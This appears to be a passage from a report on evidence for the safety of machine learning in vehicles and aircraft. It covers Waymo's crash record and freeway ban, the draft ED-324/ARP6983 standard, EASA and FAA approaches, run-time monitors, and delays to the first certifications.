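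TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. The lower rate of being rear-ended is some evidence against the worry that cautious robotaxis brake unpredictably and cause crashes behind them.

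Chance cannot explain results this large. With about 185 injury crashes, random variation would move Waymo's rate by only about 15% either way. Errors in the human benchmark could matter more, but even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. Better vehicle technology doesn't fully explain the results either, because the reductions in insurance claims were almost as large when compared with recent models that had driver assistance.

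Safety results vary considerably by location. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Waymo vehicles had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco. A company that had tested only in Phoenix and assumed the same improvement in San Francisco would have greatly overestimated it.

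The record is weakest on deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5% chance of causing none over that distance. Waymo has only just driven far enough for a record of no deaths to be meaningful evidence, and the national rate includes rural roads that its taxis rarely use. Waymo's fleet drove around 100 million more miles in the first half of 2026, so this evidence should improve quickly if the software stays similar enough for the miles to be combined.

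Federal crash-reporting rules, which are separate from UL 4600, allowed independent researchers to check Waymo's results. Their method involved reading every crash account, which Teoh and colleagues warn will become impractical as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues recommend better national data on crashes and mileage.

### The freeway ban

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway rides nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its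 self-driving cars*, 2026). By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

None of the freeway incidents would appear in a count of injury crashes. In UL 4600's terms, the lagging indicators looked excellent while a leading indicator was failing. An SPI on how often cars enter closed roads could have revealed the problem if someone had defined one and set a threshold.

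UL 4600 already mentioned similar hazards. Its 2023 scope text describes a truck that drives around a blocked road, and a developer that has to identify roads under repair quickly enough to keep its vehicles off them. A prompt can remind a team to consider construction sites, but the team still needs evidence that its cars recognise them, including on a freeway where patrol cars block the lanes.

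The ban is also an example of a regulator relying on field evidence, which puts such evidence at step 4 on the usability scale. The regulator used it to restrict a service that was already running.

### How much the fleet record settles

Supporters of driverless cars can reasonably argue that the fleet record has resolved much of the safety question without any proof about a component. Passengers and pedestrians care whether the car hits people, and a proof that a network tolerates small changes to photographs is weak evidence of that. Crash statistics reflect the whole system, including the sensors, the planner, the maps and the company's operations, so they account for how well the rest of the car makes up for a flawed detector. For ordinary injury crashes on city streets where Waymo already operates, they are much better evidence than anything verification researchers have produced.

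The objection is that Waymo had to put driverless cars on public roads to get its first 7.1 million miles, so those miles could not have justified the decision to put them there. Each new city, type of road or major software change raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Crash totals also don't show which component is at fault, or whether a rare failure, such as a detector missing people in wheelchairs at night, has not yet come up.

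The objection is strongest for a company without a large fleet. It cannot rely on Waymo's record, because its software and sensors are different, and it must choose, as Waymo once did, between launching on limited evidence and not launching at all. Better component testing would help such companies the most, but they have the least money to pay for the research.

### A legal duty for trucks

Federal law may soon require safety cases for driverless trucks. In May 2026, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House transportation committee introduced the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion bill mainly about roads, bridges and railways (NACo, 2026). According to UL Standards & Engagement, the bill would also require makers of driverless commercial vehicles that cross state lines to have a safety case, with arguments and evidence that each vehicle is at least as safe as one without automated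 driving.

That would supply a legal standard for how safe is safe enough, which UL 4600 leaves out. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, recommends it as a way to build the safety case. The publisher wants companies to use its standard, but the recommendation is reasonable because the third edition already covers trucks.

Finding the evidence would be harder. A company whose trucks had driven 5 million miles without a death could be 95% confident only that their fatality rate was below 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the national rate in RAND's study. It would have to rely mostly on simulation, engineering records and component tests to show that its trucks were as safe as human drivers.

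## How results enter standards and approvals, and what stands in for missing evidence

A robotaxi company can collect crash data while its cars carry passengers, but an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before the first passenger boards. It usually does so by following a standard the regulator has already accepted, such as DO-178C for software. Once such a standard includes a method from research, later applicants no longer have to argue from scratch that the method is sound.

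Aviation has no accepted standard of this type for ML. The committee that produced the 2021 Statement of Concerns is writing one, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

### ED-324 / ARP6983

The committee described its progress in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
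| 2019 | SAE International and EUROCAE form the committee |
| April 2021 | The committee publishes the Statement of Concerns |
| December 2024 | It publishes an agreed set of terms |
| April 2025 | The first SAE ballot on the draft standard closes, with about 1,800 comments |
| August 2025 | EUROCAE opens the draft for 45 days of outside comment |
| March 2026 | Planned date of the second SAE ballot |
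| June 2026 | Planned publication |

The committee had to deal with about 160 comments a month to be ready for the second ballot, and it missed the publication date. Its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The next meeting is on 7 December, so another delay would be no surprise. The guide to use cases has slipped further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. A company that adopts the standard as soon as it appears may have to work without official examples for six months.

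The draft keeps the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware unchanged and adds a layer between them. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", one or more models plus the data processing they need. For a runway detector, that would include the code that resizes each camera image and the code that turns the network's output into a position. A fault in either piece of code could mislead the pilot even if the network made no errors, so it makes sense to assure the code and the network together.

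The first issue of the standard covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, and only functions up to design assurance level (DAL) C. Developers cannot use it if the usual hazard analysis puts the function at Level A or B. SAE International and EUROCAE present this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first issue also excludes human factors and information security. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in a second issue. Its analysis of the gaps in that area is due in mid-2027, so reinforcement learning is roughly where supervised learning was in 2021.

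The standard draws partly on two of the four efforts. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee considered AMLAS, UL 4600 and a French white paper on certifying ML when it developed its main concepts. Those sources mostly deal with how to organise development and argue for the result. The committee treats safety as meeting performance thresholds derived from each system's requirements. An applicant can therefore use the standard to plan its work, but still has to justify its own thresholds.

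The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. This is reasonable, because a team can document every training decision and still end up with a poor network, as TaxiNet's retraining showed. But tests of the finished network can't reveal much about conditions missing from the test set, and records of how the team chose its data may expose the omission. A safety case needs both kinds of evidence, though if a regulator had to choose, evidence about the finished network would matter more because that network is what operates in flight.

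### What EASA's proposed rules leave open

EASA needs the standard to keep to its own timetable. It published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. EASA describes the rules as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and they cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that the rules classify a system by how much authority it has, then adjust the assurance requirements to its effect on safety.

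These rules are general. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it had not appeared by 10 September. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent. EASA is extending its guidance to reinforcement learning about a year before the standards committee expects to finish listing the gaps.

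The older gaps remain. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) summarised the proposed rules, Issue 03 and MLEAP, and suggested questions for regulators to ask applicants. These cover how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the data is representative, and how the developer verified the model's generalisation and robustness "at an appropriate level of performance". The paper requires no particular method for data, generalisation or robustness, and sets no thresholds.

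Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that developers have EASA's objectives but no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. MLEAP had found that generalisation bounds were inconclusive for deep networks, so it would have been premature to require them. A fixed accuracy figure would also be unsuitable, since 99% might be ample for a system that suggests a cruising altitude but far too low for one that lands the aircraft. But leaving the choice open means that applicants may spend years collecting evidence before they learn whether it is enough.

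### The road standards

Carmakers now have two standards for problems that ISO 26262 handles badly. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera and its neural network may both work as designed and still miss a pedestrian standing in front of a low sun. Developers following the standard sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known, then test and redesign the system until the remaining risk is acceptable.

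This suits ML better than ISO 26262 does, because it allows for the fact that nobody can list every situation in advance. Developers still have to estimate the risk from situations they haven't thought of and define what is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data sets, verification and monitoring in service, and calls for an assurance argument that brings the evidence together. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, includes it in an overview of international standards.

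These topics are close to the stages of AMLAS, which came out almost four years earlier. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence because many groups were working on similar lifecycles by 2021, including the French team whose white paper informed the aviation standard.

ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) when an industry needs a document before there is enough agreement for a full standard. The experts could agree on which topics a developer must address, but neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor ISO 21448 gives an error rate at which a pedestrian detector is safe enough.

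### Asking less of the ML component

A developer who cannot get the evidence can sometimes change the system so that it needs less, for example by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). York's stop-sign example had 1,728 combinations of conditions to cover, with four settings each for rain and fog. If the car drives only in conditions without rain or fog, 108 combinations remain, but the developer now needs evidence that the car will notice when rain starts and can stop safely.

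Another way is to use ML only where a failure would do limited harm. Level C is for functions whose failure would reduce safety margins or add significantly to the crew's work. For large aircraft, regulators want failures this severe to happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for the catastrophic failures associated with Level A.

Regulators normally judge software by how rigorously engineers developed it rather than by a failure rate, but these figures show roughly how much the limit helps. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, a developer would need about 300,000 flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the first figure. A hundred aircraft flying continuously would log those hours in about four months, but they would need more than 3,400 years to log enough for the second figure.

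But the limit excludes some of the most valuable uses. Daedalean, which worked with EASA on its first neural network studies, once planned to upgrade its visual landing system to Level B by 2024 so it could land an aircraft in an emergency. The first issue of ED-324 would not cover that system.

### Giving a simple monitor the final say

Run-time assurance is a more ambitious substitute for missing evidence. A complex function controls the aircraft, and a simple monitor switches control to a trusted backup if the aircraft gets close to a safety limit. Control engineers have used the idea since the 1990s. The TIGARS team adapted its monitors from ASTM International's 2017 standard for run-time assurance, F3269. A 2021 revision extended the standard from unmanned aircraft to aircraft in general.

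Suppose an ML component plans the route of a delivery drone that must never cross a boundary around an airport. The drone's top speed, *v*, is 20 metres per second. The monitor and backup take up to *t* = 0.5 seconds to respond, the drone can slow down at *a* = 4 metres per second squared, and its measured distance from the boundary may be wrong by *e* = 5 metres. The backup needs this much room to stop:

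*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e* = 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres

If the monitor takes over whenever the drone comes within 65 metres of the boundary, the drone will stop in time. This is true even if the planner is badly trained or heads straight for the airport at full speed. Engineers still need evidence about the brakes, the position sensor and the effect of wind, but they know how to get it. The monitor is a few lines of ordinary code that they can verify under DO-178C.

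The same approach is much harder to apply to a neural network that uses camera images to tell an aircraft where the runway is. The drone's monitor works because it can measure the relevant distance. On the aircraft, the network supplies that measurement, and a monitor that could do so equally well would make the network unnecessary. Developers therefore often use a monitor that raises an alarm when an image doesn't resemble the training data.

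The developer then has to show that this monitor works. If the network gives a dangerously wrong position on one landing in 1,000, and the complete system has to keep such errors below one in a million landings, the monitor can miss at most one in 1,000 of the network's dangerous errors. To show that with 95% confidence, the developer has to test the monitor on about 3,000 such errors, and the monitor has to catch every one.

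At one error per 1,000 landings, collecting about 3,000 errors would take about 3 million landings. Testing the complete system directly against the one-in-a-million target would take about as many, so the monitor does not reduce the testing needed.

The developer can save time by creating failures artificially, for example by adding fog to images or simulating a dirty lens. But the engineers have already thought of these conditions, and the monitor was meant to catch the ones they hadn't. Resemblance to the training data is also an imperfect guide to whether the network will fail, because it may handle a strange-looking image correctly and fail on one that looks ordinary.

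False alarms also cause problems. If the monitor wrongly rejects the images on 1% of landings, crews will abandon about ten good approaches for every dangerous error the network makes. Crews may start to ignore the alarm, and each abandoned approach carries some risk.

A cruder check can be easier to defend. A satellite position accurate to 10 metres isn't good enough to keep an aircraft on the centreline, but it can reveal that a network's position estimate is off by 50 metres. The developer could then argue fairly strongly that the check would catch large errors, and would need other evidence only for smaller ones. This would work best where small errors are tolerable, such as on a wide runway.

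Even a good monitor may not make approval much easier. Aircraft designers can often assign a lower assurance level to a part if an independent part protects against its failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the assurance level of an ML component just because it is inside a larger system, and that the agency is still exploring run-time monitors as a means of compliance. A developer therefore can't yet count on a monitor to make a Level B function approvable.

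### What the FAA accepted from Collins

The FAA began looking at ML a little later than EASA, around 2021 or 2022, and chose to learn from individual projects before writing general rules, an approach set out in its 2024 roadmap. Under the roadmap, developers should use existing certification methods unless those are clearly inadequate, and start with functions where a failure would matter little. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals are for learned AI only.

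The roadmap also encourages developers to gain experience in lower-risk settings, such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Aviation could build a service record this way, as Waymo did on city streets, with fewer people exposed to risk.

When the rules don't cover a question about a project, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. It is at Level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

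Collins submitted descriptions of the network, its ODD, and the training data and process, along with test results showing that the network met its requirements. The FAA agreed to a means of compliance based on this kind of evidence and recorded it in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. Cofer, who co-wrote the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, works for Collins, so the account's description of the project as proof that ML can be certified deserves some caution. But the agreement is real and has an FAA project number.

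In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then support with evidence. For a function like this one, the characteristics might mean the following.

| Characteristic | Possible evidence for an altitude adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the network matches the expected altitudes in the development data |
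| Behaviour | What it recommends in normal conditions, and what it does when an input is outside its design range |
| Expected error | How far its recommendations are likely to be off on new flights |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the network's calculation is |
| Sensitivity | How much the recommended altitude changes if the aircraft's weight changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Data that covers the full range of valid inputs |

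Collins chose a favourable case. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for as many situations as the engineers want to test, as the lookup tables do for ACAS Xu. If the inputs are a few physical quantities, the engineers can also check that the data covers their ranges. Neither is possible for a camera network, so the Collins agreement is a poor guide to whether the FAA would accept similar evidence for a runway detector.

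With this agreement, test evidence for a small advisory network is at about step 3 on the usability scale. An issue paper is narrower than a standard, but it records a regulator's acceptance. The evidence would reach step 4 if the FAA relied on it to approve the finished equipment, but the account includes no such approval.

### How different the two routes are

EASA was receiving proposals to use neural networks around the time it published guidance on them, so the usual description of it as guidance-first is a little misleading. Daedalean applied to certify a neural network that spots other aircraft in December 2021, the same month EASA published Issue 01 of its concept paper. By April 2022, EASA had received proposals to use neural networks in "recent certification projects", according to its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). That document is a special condition,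 a legal requirement EASA adds when its normal rules do not cover a new technology. It required applicants to meet every applicable objective in the concept paper.

EASA issued the special condition on 19 April 2022 with no associated means of compliance. Its objectives therefore applied to real projects two weeks before research into ways of meeting them began under MLEAP.

EASA's approach has an advantage for researchers because anyone can read the objectives and try to meet them. An issue paper settles a question for one applicant, and other companies and universities may learn little about what the regulator accepted or why. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both regulators publish more detailed papers for common uses of AI. Such papers would probably help more than another list of principles, because researchers could see what evidence had been good enough.

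In practice, both regulators want a first applicant to propose a fixed model in a function of limited criticality. They differ mainly in procedure, but if they can't agree on a common process, a manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic may have to produce two sets of evidence for the same network.

### The wait for a first certificate

Daedalean's traffic detector was a harder test than Collins's altitude adviser, because it interprets camera images and was to be certified at Level C. The FAA and EASA both worked on the detector, and its expected certification date changed several times.

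| Source | Expected certification |
|---|---|
| Daedalean, in a roadmap from about 2022 | 2023 |
| Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* | The end of 2024 or early 2025 |
| AIN (2025) | The end of 2025 |

By June 2025, three and a half years after the application, the regulators had completed two of the four audits, according to AIN. In aviation software projects, these audits normally cover planning, development, verification and a final review, in that order. The remaining two were therefore probably the ones that would examine the test evidence most closely.

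Missing evidence may not be the only reason for the delay. Daedalean was a start-up trying to take a new type of product through two regulators at once. In August 2025, the company announced that Destinus would acquire it. AOPA, the US pilots' association, reported that Destinus planned to use the technology in unmanned aircraft. That plan might have made a cockpit product for private pilots less of a priority.

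In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA's first approval to be for a system that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of a runway, with traffic detection to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025. Neither these accounts nor Ryan's September 2026 report records either regulator certifying a finished airborne product with an ML component.
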